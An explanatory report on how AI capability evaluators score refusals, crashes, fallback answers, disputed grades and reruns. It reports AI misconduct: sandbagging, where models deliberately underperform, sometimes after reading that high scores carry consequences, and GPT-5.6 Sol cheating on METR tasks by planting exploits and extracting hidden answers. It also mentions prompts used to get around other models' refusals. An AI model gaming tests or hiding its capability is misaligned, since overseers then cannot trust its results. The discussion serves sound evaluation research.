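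Evaluators can check automated methods against human labels, but human readers are unreliable on borderline cases. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), two annotators labelled 500 pairs of responses. They agreed on about 97% of the refusals but only 49% of the partial refusals. Their overall agreement was still almost 96%, because clear refusals dominated the sample. An evaluator concerned mainly with vague answers should report agreement on those separately.

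Humans also cannot read every transcript of a large evaluation. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading a selection, including runs where a model failed easy tasks but solved harder ones, and checking a sample of the transcripts in which the automated search found nothing. An evaluator can use that second sample to roughly correct the refusal count. Suppose it shows that the search finds 80% of real refusals and raises no false alarms. The 20 refusals found in the invented test then imply about 20 ÷ 0.8 = 25 in total, so about five are hidden among the wrong answers. An evaluator might arrive at the 80% upper bound this way without knowing which five items they are.

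An evaluator should count empty and incomplete runs before removing them from the data, because an empty reply may mean that a filter silently blocked the output. Dubois and colleagues removed these runs before they searched for refusals, which is sensible for most purposes but can leave such blocks uncounted.

### When does a long task break off?

When an agent works through hundreds of steps, a yes-or-no label doesn't show when the refusal came. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) measures this for several models on 10 tasks from ExploitBench, where an agent tries to build a working attack from a known flaw in the Chrome browser's V8 engine. CAISI counted how many messages the agent completed before the model or its safeguards refused further steps, up to 300 turns, and averaged the counts.

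GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, never refused on these tasks, but it refused most of a separate set of 30 single questions with an openly malicious purpose. A refusal rate from short questions would therefore have been a poor guide to its behavior in long technical work.

The measure also helps separate refusal from inability. On the full ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 captured 21.4% of the available flags (marks of progress towards a complete attack), while Anthropic's Mythos Preview captured 57.2% with its system-level safeguards off. Since GLM-5.2 refused nothing in the 10 tasks, open refusals probably explain little of the gap. But this generalises from 10 tasks to a benchmark with 41 flaws, and it doesn't rule out less visible forms of refusal.

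Very different patterns can produce the same average number of messages. An average of 150 could mean that all ten tasks stopped at message 150, or that the filter blocked five immediately and the other five ran to 300. In the second case, the agent had a full attempt at half the tasks. A late refusal may also come after the agent has done the dangerous part. Evaluators who use this measure should publish the message count for each task and what the agent had achieved by the time it stopped.

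### Items that the model refuses only sometimes

Wintermute and colleagues found that refusals were inconsistent between runs of the same task. An evaluator with several runs per item can average over all of them and count refusals as failures, average over the answered runs only, or take the best run. Here are three invented items with five runs each:

| Item | Results of the five runs | Average, all runs | Average, answered runs | Best run |
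|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 correct, 1 wrong, 2 refused | 40% | 66.7% | 100% |
| B | 1 correct, 4 refused | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| C | 1 wrong, 4 refused | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | | 20% | 55.6% | 66.7% |

The average over all runs estimates what a user gets from a single attempt, so it suits a test of deployed behaviour. The average over answered runs is closer to underlying capability, provided that the model's refusals are unrelated to whether it would have succeeded. It can be based on very few runs, as with item B, which scores 100% from one answer. An item that the model refuses on every run has no average over answered runs and stays missing.

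Taking the best run shows whether the model can succeed at least once, which is relevant to an attacker who can keep trying. But refusals still lower this score, because they use up attempts. Let r be the chance of a refusal on each run, q the chance of success when the model answers, and k the number of runs. If the runs are independent, then

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − (1 − r) × q)^k

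With r = 40%, q = 50% and five runs, the chance that at least one run succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83%. Without refusals it would be 1 − 0.5⁵ = 97%. More runs reduce the difference, but they also make a correct answer by luck more likely. A model that guesses blindly five times on a four-option question has a 76% chance of being right at least once, so scoring by the best run is a poor choice for multiple-choice tests.

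A majority label also discards evidence. Weidener and colleagues label each prompt by the most common result of its five runs, which is reasonable for comparing how models refuse. But in a capability test, an item that the model solved twice and refused three times would count as refused. A better rule for measuring underlying capability is to treat an item as missing only if no run produced an answer.

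Repeated runs should also be close together in time. Providers change their safeguards, so averaging runs from different months may combine results from different systems. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes repeated tests of the same biology prompts over three months. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of the hazardous prompts rose by almost 30% after Google introduced new blocks outside the model, while GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 began refusing less often. LatchBio found that its results for Grok 4.6 also changed between versions that xAI served under the same name.

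### Deliberate underperformance

The hardest form to detect is deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, where a model gives a wrong answer when it could have given the right one. Researchers have trained or instructed models to fail chosen questions while answering others normally. Some models have also underperformed without being instructed to, after reading in the test materials that a high score would have unwelcome consequences. Attempts to detect sandbagging have had mixed success, especially when a model imitates a weaker model's errors. Further training on correct solutions has often recovered the hidden skill. Because the researchers created these conditions on purpose, the experiments provide little evidence of how often sandbagging occurs in ordinary evaluations.

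A transcript sometimes shows that a model refused a task rather than being unable to do it, for example if the model's written reasoning mentions that it is being tested. But as the International Network points out, a model may react to signs of a test without writing anything about them, and researchers do not yet know how to measure this well.

A score far below chance can suggest that a model is withholding answers it knows. On 100 four-option questions, blind guessing gives about 25 correct answers, with a standard deviation of 4.3. A model that gets only 10 right is more than three standard deviations below that. Ignorance can hardly explain such a low score, because the model would need to know the right answers to avoid them so reliably. A fault in the scoring program could also explain it. This method would not detect a model that fails only a few of the questions it could answer.

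No scoring rule can correct for undetected underperformance. Every rule in the previous section starts from the counts of correct, wrong and missing items. Suppose two models get the same 25 items wrong. One cannot do any of them, while the other could do five but answered those wrongly on purpose. Their records are identical, so every rule gives them the same score. The evaluator could allow for this by treating all 25 wrong answers as missing, but the range would then run from 45% to 100%. To tell the two models apart, the evaluator has to change the test conditions, for instance by training the model on correct solutions and testing it again.

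## Does testing with the safeguards off solve the problem?

Any rule for scoring refused items requires an assumption about how the model would have answered them. To avoid that assumption, an evaluator can get the answers by switching off the system-level filters, testing a helpful-only model, or rewording the items.

With the filters off, the model still has the weights that the public will use, so the new results are directly comparable with the old ones. But a model that learned in training to decline certain requests will still decline them.

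Using a helpful-only model removes most trained refusals, but its weights differ from those of the released model. *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a research-only version of GPT-4o that OpenAI trained to answer risky biological questions directly. OpenAI randomly assigned experts and novices to answer such questions with help from this version, ordinary GPT-4o, or the internet. Comparing the two models shows how much the refusals reduced the help that participants got from ordinary GPT-4o.

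Rewording keeps the model the same but changes the question, usually to a milder one that draws on the same knowledge. The new question may be easier. Suppose an item asks why a pin-tumbler lock opens only with the right key, and the evaluator rewords it to ask how the pins line up when the right key goes in. The new wording includes most of the answer, which is that the pins have to line up. An evaluator can check for this by giving both wordings to a model that refuses neither. If its success rates differ, the rewording has changed the difficulty.

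### Why report results before and after safeguards?

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should test their models without safeguards to measure underlying capability and with them to measure deployed behaviour, and report both sets of results. Results with safeguards give only a lower bound on the harm someone could do through the public service, because testers can't find every way around a safeguard.

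Bowen and colleagues illustrate the argument with four models from 2024. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated underlying capability from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions in the WMDP-Chem benchmark. Its designers chose questions related to dangerous knowledge but mild enough that models almost never refuse them. To measure how the deployed models behaved, Bowen and colleagues had GPT-4o turn the questions into open-ended requests that resembled real misuse, and kept the 39 that a safety classifier labelled unsafe. A separate automated grader then judged whether each model complied.

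| Model | Accuracy on mild questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

Bowen and colleagues assume, for illustration, that accuracy above 60% is unacceptably high. With that threshold, a reader who saw only the accuracy figures would treat o1 and GPT-4o alike, and would not know that GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and so would need stronger safeguards before release. A reader who saw only the compliance figures would treat o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro alike, although o1 knew much more of the relevant chemistry. Someone who stole o1's weights or trained away its refusals would gain more than from the other two models, so o1's developer should concentrate on preventing both.

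The study is stronger evidence for reporting both figures than for any verdict on the four models. With 39 requests, the difference between 10% and 15% compliance is only about two requests, though the gap between 15% and 50% is too large to plausibly be chance. The accuracy figures come from the released models answering mild questions, so they are a proxy for results without safeguards. They also measure knowledge of chemistry, which is only part of what a person would need to cause harm.

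A low score full of refusals doesn't show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, because the test didn't measure the capability. This weakens the objection that a developer needs to show only that its model either lacks the capability or reliably refuses. Bowen and colleagues give a different, convincing reply to the objection, which is that evaluations should also help people plan. If a weak model complies with everything, that suggests the developer's safeguards may fail on a stronger successor. A strong model still needs protection against theft even if it refuses everything.

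### What do government evaluators switch off?

For the capability tests in its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI disabled the system-level safeguards on the closed US models Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. For the tests of safeguards and security, it ran US models with these safeguards on, in the configuration available to the public. All models kept their model-level safeguards throughout. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and added no filters, because someone who downloads the model would have none either.

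The UK AISI and CAISI also disabled system-level safeguards on the closed US models in their joint test of Kimi K3. According to NIST, they did this "to reduce refusals" and measure maximal capabilities. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the cyber tasks.

These settings reduce refusals but may not eliminate them, because the trained refusals are part of the weights. We can't tell how many remain from CAISI's count of how far each model got before refusing, because CAISI made that count with the filters on. Any remaining refusals could distort comparisons between closed and open-weight models. On CTF-Archive, a set of hacking challenges, CAISI gives Opus 4.8 a score of 48.4% and GLM-5.2 a score of 39.3%, a gap of 9 points. If Opus 4.8 had refused a tenth of the challenges and CAISI had counted these as failures, its underlying capability could be as high as 58.4%, and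 the gap could be as wide as 19 points. Refusals by GLM-5.2 would make the gap look too wide.

Open-weight models seem to lose few items to refusals. UK AISI reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that safeguards hardly affected its tests of recent open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused tasks, mainly in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), and AISI obtained results by retrying them a few times. The new answers came from the same model, so they don't make the results less comparable. AISI concluded that the open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones. If the closed models refused some tasks and the open-weight models did not, the true gap is longer.

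Testing open-weight and closed models with the same settings also doesn't make their scores equally relevant to risk. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its trained refusals, as CAISI points out, so its underlying capability is available to the public. Users of a closed model normally face both its trained refusals and its filters. To measure what each release makes available to an attacker, an evaluator would therefore test the open-weight model without refusals and the closed model with its safeguards on.

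Test settings can also differ in other ways. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI compares helpful-only versions of its two open-weight models with Kimi K2, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek R1 on questions about biological threats. Only OpenAI's models could browse the web. OpenAI had no helpful-only versions of the other three models, so it had to use special prompts to get around their refusals. The results support OpenAI's broad conclusion that all these models seem able to assemble the relevant information, but these differences make the results a poor basis for ranking the models. OpenAI graded the answers with a version of its o1-preview model from before safeguards were added, which presumably made the grader less likely to refuse to read them.

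A model tested with "safeguards off" may still refuse. Bowen and colleagues found that Meta had described some of its cybersecurity tests as "without guardrails" even though the models kept refusing. Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of its models without stating how often they refused. Evaluators should therefore count refusals again after changing the settings, and publish the new count.

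Many outside evaluators can't turn the safeguards off. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI, a non-profit that tests AI models, could not finish its cyber benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so consistently, while GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks. SaferAI could report the refusals as deployed behaviour, but it had no complete result for Opus 4.7's underlying capability. Bowen and colleagues recommend that the law require developers to give government safety agencies access to versions without safeguards. They acknowledge that making such versions creates a security risk, since a thief would gain more from a model that never refuses, and propose strict limits on who can use them.

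### Is a helpful-only model as capable as the released one?

Bowen and colleagues' definition requires a version without safeguards to be at least as capable as the released model on subjects where neither refuses. But McCaslin and colleagues point out that in two chemical and biological evaluations of OpenAI's o1 in 2024, the version with safeguards scored higher than the version without them. They suggest that training a model to be helpful-only may reduce its performance.

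Another possible explanation is that the version without safeguards was an earlier snapshot that missed some of the later training. McCaslin and colleagues note that earlier snapshots are often less capable. On a small test, the difference could also be due to chance. Whatever the cause, an evaluator who had tested only the version without safeguards would have understated what o1 could do on those two tests.

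Removing a model's safeguards often causes only a small loss of capability. Bowen and colleagues made helpful-only versions of Meta's Llama-3 models and found that refusals dropped sharply while accuracy on WMDP-Chem stayed the same. In September 2026, Anthropic published a test of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, that included a version altered to refuse less. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the altered model could still do most of its normal tasks. ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ* (2026) reports that the two versions performed about equally in science, that the altered one did a few percent worse on some of the cyber tests, and that it still refused between 2% and 12% of requests in three tests of refusal. Even this version would therefore probably leave a few gaps in a capability test.

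Losing even a few points can change the conclusion when the score is close to the danger threshold. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers who test only an alternative version estimate how its capability differs from the released model's, for instance by running both on another benchmark that is hard enough to show a difference. If the helpful-only model scores 4 points lower on that benchmark, its score on the dangerous items is probably also somewhat too low. Adding 4 points would correct this only roughly, because the loss could differ between subjects.

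### What does a score "with fallback" measure?

Some benchmark listings from 2026 give a model's score "with fallback", meaning a second model answered the requests the first refused or its filter blocked. The practice became common in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with filters for subjects such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. In Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, automatically answered the blocked requests. Evaluators who connected to Fable 5 directly could turn the fallback on or accept the refusals.

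Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, tested Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 as the fallback. Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in the company's Intelligence Index and ranked first with a blended score of 64.9. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) also reports scores with this fallback.

A score with fallback measures the capability of the two models together:

score with fallback = (share the first model answered × its success rate) + (share passed on × the fallback model's success rate)

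The success rate of the fallback model, Opus 4.8, replaces g in the earlier formula for missing items. But how often Opus 4.8 succeeds on the blocked tasks doesn't determine how often Fable 5 would have succeeded on them.

The effect is largest where the filter blocks everything. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives Fable 5 a fallback rate of 100% on ProgramBench, a programming test, so any score with fallback would come entirely from Opus 4.8's answers. According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Opus 4.8 scored between 79% and 88% on the test. Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5, scored between 84% and 93%.

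An average over many tests can hide a large difference on one of them. When Vals AI counted Fable 5's refusals as failures, the model's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and its rank from second to 94th. Fable 5 might have answered all the diverted questions correctly, so its own capability on this test could be anywhere from 55.56% to at least 93.18%.

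For the newer Fable 5.1, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) also reports how many tasks a fallback model helped with. On SRE Bench, Fable 5.1 had help on 195 of the 262 tasks. It scored 22.90% with fallback, which corresponds to 60 successes, and 10.69%, or 28 successes, when assisted tasks were counted as failures. Fable 5.1 therefore solved 28 of the 67 tasks it handled alone, and the other 32 successes came from the 195 tasks with help.

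| | SRE Bench | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 262 | 267 |
| Tasks with help from a fallback model | 195 | 23 |
| Score with fallback | 22.9% | 85.0% |
| Score with assisted tasks marked wrong | 10.7% | 79.0% |
| Success rate on unassisted tasks | 41.8% | 86.5% |
| Worst-case bounds for Fable 5.1 alone | 10.7% to 85.1% | 79.0% to 87.6% |

The published Terminal-Bench 2.1 figures provide a good deal of information about Fable 5.1, because it handled more than nine in ten tasks alone. On SRE Bench, the bounds are so wide that a reader can learn almost nothing about its underlying capability from the score. The 41.8% success rate on unassisted tasks is no better an estimate, since the filter may have left it an easier set of tasks.

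In longer tasks, the fallback model may take over partway. This happened on the Agents' Last Exam benchmark, where the software recorded the switch in a separate log entry that evaluators had to search for. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, the pass rate on diverted tasks was 17.6%, and the composite was 22.0%. The article also gives a refusal rate of about 35%, but if 35% of tasks were diverted, the composite would be about 21.0%. The figures may come from different sets of tasks or use different weights, and readers can't tell which without the counts.

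A score with fallback can also change when the filter does. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* reports results from after Anthropic re-released Fable 5 with an additional cybersecurity filter, which sent more harmless programming requests to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored 54.8% on the software test APEX-SWE, about 10 points lower than in June. Mercor attributes the change to the filter. If that is right, the drop is not evidence of a change in the model's underlying skill.

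DeepLearning.AI argues that a score without the filters would not settle the matter either, because it would describe a version of Fable 5 that the public can't use. That is a fair point for a customer deciding whether to buy access, but a danger threshold for underlying capability needs scores from that version. Anthropic based its June 2026 warning about biological and chemical weapons on Mythos 5 without safeguards. Scores with fallback are a useful measure of deployed behaviour if the users in question also have the fallback turned on.

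### When can an evaluator merge results from two versions?

Suppose the evaluator of the invented test obtains a helpful-only version of the model and runs it on the 20 refused items. It gets 14 right and 6 wrong. The totals become 59 correct, 31 wrong and 10 unresolved, and the worst-case bounds narrow from 45%–75% to 59%–69%. The helpful-only version got 70% of the refused items right, while the released model got 64.3% of the items it answered right, so dropping the refused items would have slightly understated the capability.

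The new bounds are valid only if the helpful-only version performs like the released model. The evaluator can test this by running it on the 70 items that the released model answered. Suppose it gets 44 right and the released model got 45. Two equally capable versions will differ on some items by luck. If they differ on ten, their total scores will typically differ by about √10, or 3 items, so a difference of one item is no evidence of a gap. The evaluator can reasonably merge the results, though a test of 70 items could miss a real loss of a few points.

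Running the helpful-only version on all the answered items can also help the evaluator find unrecognised refusals. If that version solves several items that the released model got wrong, some of those wrong answers may have been refusals, and the evaluator can read the transcripts of those items to check.

Now suppose instead that the helpful-only version gets only 39 of the 70 right. It loses eight items that the released model solved and gains two, which is a net loss of six and nearly twice the typical chance difference. The evaluator should then report the versions separately:

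| | Released model | Helpful-only version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45 | 53 |
| Wrong | 25 | 37 |
| Refused | 20 | 0 |
| Unresolved | 10 | 10 |
| Worst-case bounds | 45% to 75% | 53% to 63% |

The table assumes that the ten unresolved items remain unresolved for both versions. Merging would still give 59%–69%, but the upper end could be too low, because the weaker version may have failed items that the released model could pass. A correct answer from a weaker version is better evidence than a wrong one, so the evaluator could count the 14 correct answers as successes and treat the 6 wrong ones as still missing, which gives 59%–75%.

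Merging the two sets of results is easiest to justify when both come from the same weights and the evaluator has only switched off a filter. The tools, time limits, number of attempts and grading must also be the same, since a rerun with twice as many attempts could succeed for that reason alone. Answers to reworded items belong in a separate column unless the evaluator has shown that the rewording didn't change their difficulty. Answers from a fallback model should never fill the gaps in another model's capability score.

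If the test measures deployed behaviour, the evaluator should not merge the results, because the 20 refusals are results themselves. A report that covers both underlying capability and deployed behaviour therefore needs two columns, even when the two versions perform identically.

In the invented test, the helpful-only version matched the released model closely, so the merged bounds remain 59% to 69%. The 60% threshold still falls within them, and one success among the ten unresolved items would reach it.

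## What should happen to runs that end without a valid result?

The evaluator should sort the ten unresolved items in the invented test by cause before scoring them. Running out of time is some evidence about the model's ability, because slow progress may reflect a lack of skill, but a dropped connection is not.

| Cause | Treatment | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Technical fault | Rerun the item | The fault may strike hard items more often |
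| Time or token budget used up | Count a failure at that budget | A larger budget might bring success |
| Graders disagree | Discuss the answer or average the grades | The answers left out may be mostly right or mostly wrong |
| Faulty answer key | Correct it or remove the item, for every model | The key may also have rewarded wrong answers |
| Success by cheating | Close the loophole and rerun | Until then, nobody knows if the model could have solved the item honestly |

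### Did the model fail, or did the test?

Many of these decisions are defaults in evaluation software. UK AISI develops Inspect, an open-source program for running evaluations, which CAISI and METR also use. *Scoring Policy*, a page of Inspect's documentation, separates the tested model's failures from the grader model's. If the tested model's answer ignores the required format, Inspect marks it wrong. If the grader model returns a verdict that Inspect can't read, Inspect marks the item "unscored" and leaves it out of the denominator. This division is sensible because an unreadable verdict is a fault in the grading.

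UK AISI gives an example with four items: one is correct, one is wrong, one ended in an error and one has an unreadable verdict. Inspect leaves out the last two and reports an accuracy of 1 ÷ 2 = 50%. But evaluators can also set Inspect to grade whatever a crashed run had produced before it stopped. If the third item crashed while the model was still working, and the unfinished work is wrong, the accuracy becomes 1 ÷ 3 = 33%.

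By default, Inspect doesn't count a filter's refusal as an error, according to UK AISI's *Handling Errors*. It grades whatever the agent produced, which will usually be wrong. An evaluator who keeps Inspect's defaults therefore marks most blocked items wrong but drops items with unreadable verdicts. The resulting score combines two different assumptions about g, the share of missing items that the model would have got right.

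When a model attempts an item more than once, the summary can omit an unscored run. Suppose one of two runs is correct and the other has an unreadable verdict. By default, Inspect averages only the graded run, so the item scores 100% and the summary counts no unscored items. Evaluators should count unscored runs from the records of the individual runs, where they still appear.

### Why does rerunning only the failures raise the score?

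A technical fault is a good reason for a rerun, because the model never had a fair attempt. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that the group runs each software task six times and often has to restart because the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. If the fault is unrelated to how well the run was going, the second attempt is a fair substitute for the first.

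Reruns bias the score when the evaluator chooses which items to rerun based on their results. A model's answers vary from run to run, so a rerun can change whether an answer is correct. Suppose that in the invented test, 9 of the 25 wrong answers would become correct on a rerun, and 9 of the 45 correct answers would become wrong. If the evaluator reruns all 70 items, the number correct stays at 45. If she reruns only the wrong ones, she replaces the model's unlucky runs but keeps its lucky ones. The number correct then rises to 54, and the score on answered items rises from 64.3% to 77.1%, although the model is no more capable than before.

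Few evaluators would do this on purpose, but they can do something similar by accident. The International Network advises evaluators to read transcripts, particularly those of failed or anomalous runs, and to consider rerunning the affected parts of a test when they find a problem. Reading failed runs helps find bugs, but an evaluator who reads only those will find only the faults that lowered the score, and will miss a grader that accepts wrong answers. The Network also recommends automated scans for cheating, which catch some of the faults that raise the score.

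Automatic retries carry a similar risk, because whether a run crashes can depend on the item. UK AISI gives the example of an agent with a bug that only certain kinds of input trigger. Retries give those items more attempts, so they may have a higher chance of success.

Rerunning crashed runs can inflate the measured success rate. Suppose each run of an item has a 50% chance of success, a 30% chance of an ordinary failure and a 20% chance of a crash, and that crashes happen only in runs that were going to fail. The true success rate is 50%, but an evaluator who reruns every crash until she gets a grade will measure 50 ÷ (50 + 30) = 62.5% on average. She would get the same average by dropping the crashed runs. Both methods rely on results being missing at random, though rerunning needs this to hold only among runs of the same item.

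UK AISI recommends checking afterwards whether retried items have significantly different results from the rest. A difference is a warning sign, but it's hard to interpret because the items that crash may be easier or harder than the others. The evaluator could also rerun a random sample of the items that finished normally and see how many grades change.

It is better to write the rule for reruns before the test begins. The rule should list the faults that justify a rerun, limit the number of attempts, and apply equally to correct and wrong answers. Whoever decides whether a fault occurred should not know the item's grade.

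When only the grading failed, the evaluator should grade the model's original answer again. Inspect's retry setting can rerun the whole item, including the model's work, if the connection to a grader model breaks. This gives the model a second attempt because of a fault unrelated to its first.

Some items never finish, for example because the agent hangs each time the evaluator restarts it. Inspect lets the evaluator record such items as errors and complete the test. She can also set a limit, such as 10% of the items, beyond which the program won't do this, so that a general outage isn't mistaken for a few stuck items. The items recorded as errors still have no valid result, and if they make up 10% of the test, the worst-case bounds are 10 points wide.

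### What does running out of budget show?

An agent that uses up its budget of time or tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) has failed at that budget. CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with other models on a set of hacking challenges called CTF-Archive, with a budget of 1 million "weighted tokens". Each token the model writes counts in full. Each new token it reads counts for 23%, and every token it reads, including repeats, counts for another 2%.

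Under these weights, an agent that writes 400,000 tokens and reads 600,000 new ones has used 550,000 weighted tokens. If it keeps rereading its own history until it has read 20 million tokens in total, its usage rises by 388,000 to 938,000. The agent could then run out of budget just before a step it knew how to do.

It is correct to count a run that uses up its token budget as a failure, as long as the report gives the budget. GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% of the challenges within 1 million weighted tokens, but it might solve some of the others with a larger budget, which an attacker may be willing to pay for. Differences in budget also make scores from different evaluators hard to compare. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software problems, tend to be lower than other evaluators', and gives token budgets as one likely reason.

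An evaluator who wants to know how a model would score with a larger budget can extend only the runs that used up the original one, if she continues each from where it stopped. This avoids the bias of selective reruns, because a run that had already submitted an answer would probably have submitted the same one under a higher limit, although a model that is told its limit may pace itself to fit. Restarting the exhausted runs from the beginning would give them a second attempt that the other runs did not have. Either way, the report should state the new budget alongside the new score.

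### When is a disputed grade a missing result?

McCaslin and colleagues include sample text in their standard to show how developers should report disputed grades. They invented the test and its figures. In the sample, three graders independently mark each answer without knowing whether a person or a model wrote it. Their scores differ on 23% of the questions. They discuss each of these questions for 15 minutes and either agree on a grade or exclude the question, which removes 7% of the responses.

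The discussion settles most of the disputes, but the 7% of responses still in dispute can matter. If a model scored 61% on the other 93%, its worst-case bounds would be 56.7% and 63.7%. The standard's hypothetical laboratory test has a cut-off of 60%, which lies between those bounds, so the excluded responses could decide the result.

In another piece of sample text, graders disagree most often about answers that are technically correct but use non-standard terms or unconventional methods. If real disputes are like this, excluding them removes mostly correct answers and makes the model look less capable than it is. The effect could be largest for a strong model that finds solutions the graders did not expect.

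Evaluators can keep disputed answers in the count by combining the grades. If two graders accept an answer and one rejects it, the answer scores 1 by majority vote and 0.67 by averaging. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a majority vote can suppress a legitimate dissenting opinion, and that one senior adjudicator may have too much influence. Averaging avoids both problems, but it gives partial credit for a laboratory step that would either work or fail. Evaluators with a danger threshold can compute the overall score twice, first rejecting and then accepting every answer still in dispute. If both scores are on the same side of the threshold, they don't need to resolve the disputes.

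A faulty answer key affects every model that took the test, so the remedy should apply to all of them. In another invented example from the standard, two outside experts check the answer key, and the evaluators drop the five questions the experts disagree on. Correcting the key is better where possible, because it saves the item. McCaslin and colleagues mention grading rules too rigid to accept an answer in alternative units. Relaxing such a rule and regrading the stored answers takes little work. The evaluator should also regrade the answers marked correct, since a faulty key can lead to a wrong answer being marked correct.

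Treating every model alike becomes harder as a test ages. In January, METR (2026) removed 15 tasks from its software test and revised 53, generally because they had confusing instructions, were easy to cheat on or had scoring errors. It then recalculated results for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some of the others were no longer publicly available.

### How does METR calculate a time horizon?

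METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on the treatment of cheating. METR reports a "time horizon" instead of a percentage. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, so it measures how hard the task is rather than how long the model works on it.

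To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. In a March note on its statistical choices, METR (2026) gives the formula:

success probability = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human expert needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x), turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and σ(0) is 50%. The probability is lower for longer tasks and higher for shorter ones. METR chooses the values of h and β that best fit the model's results. It gives each task from a large family of similar tasks less weight, so that the family doesn't dominate the fit.

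A moderate change in the success rate on long tasks can move the horizon a long way. If p is the success rate on tasks of length t, the formula rearranges to

h = t × (p ÷ (1 − p))^(1/β)

For illustration, take a slope of 0.6 and consider only tasks that take an expert 16 hours:

| Success rate on 16-hour tasks | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| 45% | 11 hours |
| 65% | 45 hours |
| 85% | 288 hours |

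A rise of 40 percentage points in the success rate makes the horizon 25 times longer. (In a real fit, the slope would change too, and results on shorter tasks would hold the curve in place to some extent.)

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. METR defines cheating as raising the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

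METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind the more capable Claude Mythos. Full-time human work of 270 hours takes nearly seven weeks, and the upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, takes more than five years. According to a January post by METR (2026), its error bars have historically been much narrower, at about a factor of two in each direction.

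The estimates differ so much because the test has few long tasks. Of its 228 tasks, 31 take a human expert eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those and estimated the rest. No task is longer than 30 hours, so a horizon of 270 hours depends on extrapolating the curve far beyond the data. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks.

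A few tasks can greatly affect a result even without cheating. When METR earlier left out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the total, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from almost 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from a handful of machine-learning research tasks on which the model had done very well.

Each treatment of the cheating runs relies on a doubtful assumption. Counting them as failures assumes that the model couldn't have solved the tasks honestly, which nobody has tested. Counting them as successes treats finding a leaked answer as the software skill that the task was meant to measure. Discarding them assumes that cheating is unrelated to whether the model could have succeeded honestly. If a model cheats mainly when the honest route is too hard, discarding those runs makes it look too capable. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several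 informative long tasks, which explains why the interval is so wide.

Marking missing runs as failures does not always give the lowest possible time horizon. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve flatter, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures made the curve steeper. Counting a crashed run on a five-minute task as a failure could therefore raise the horizon. To find worst-case bounds, an evaluator would have to consider missing runs on short and long tasks separately instead of setting them all to failure and then all to success.

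METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities. The result depends heavily on which runs METR recognises as cheating and how it scores them. An undetected cheating run counts as a success under all three methods. METR also believes the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so slightly different instructions might have produced different data.

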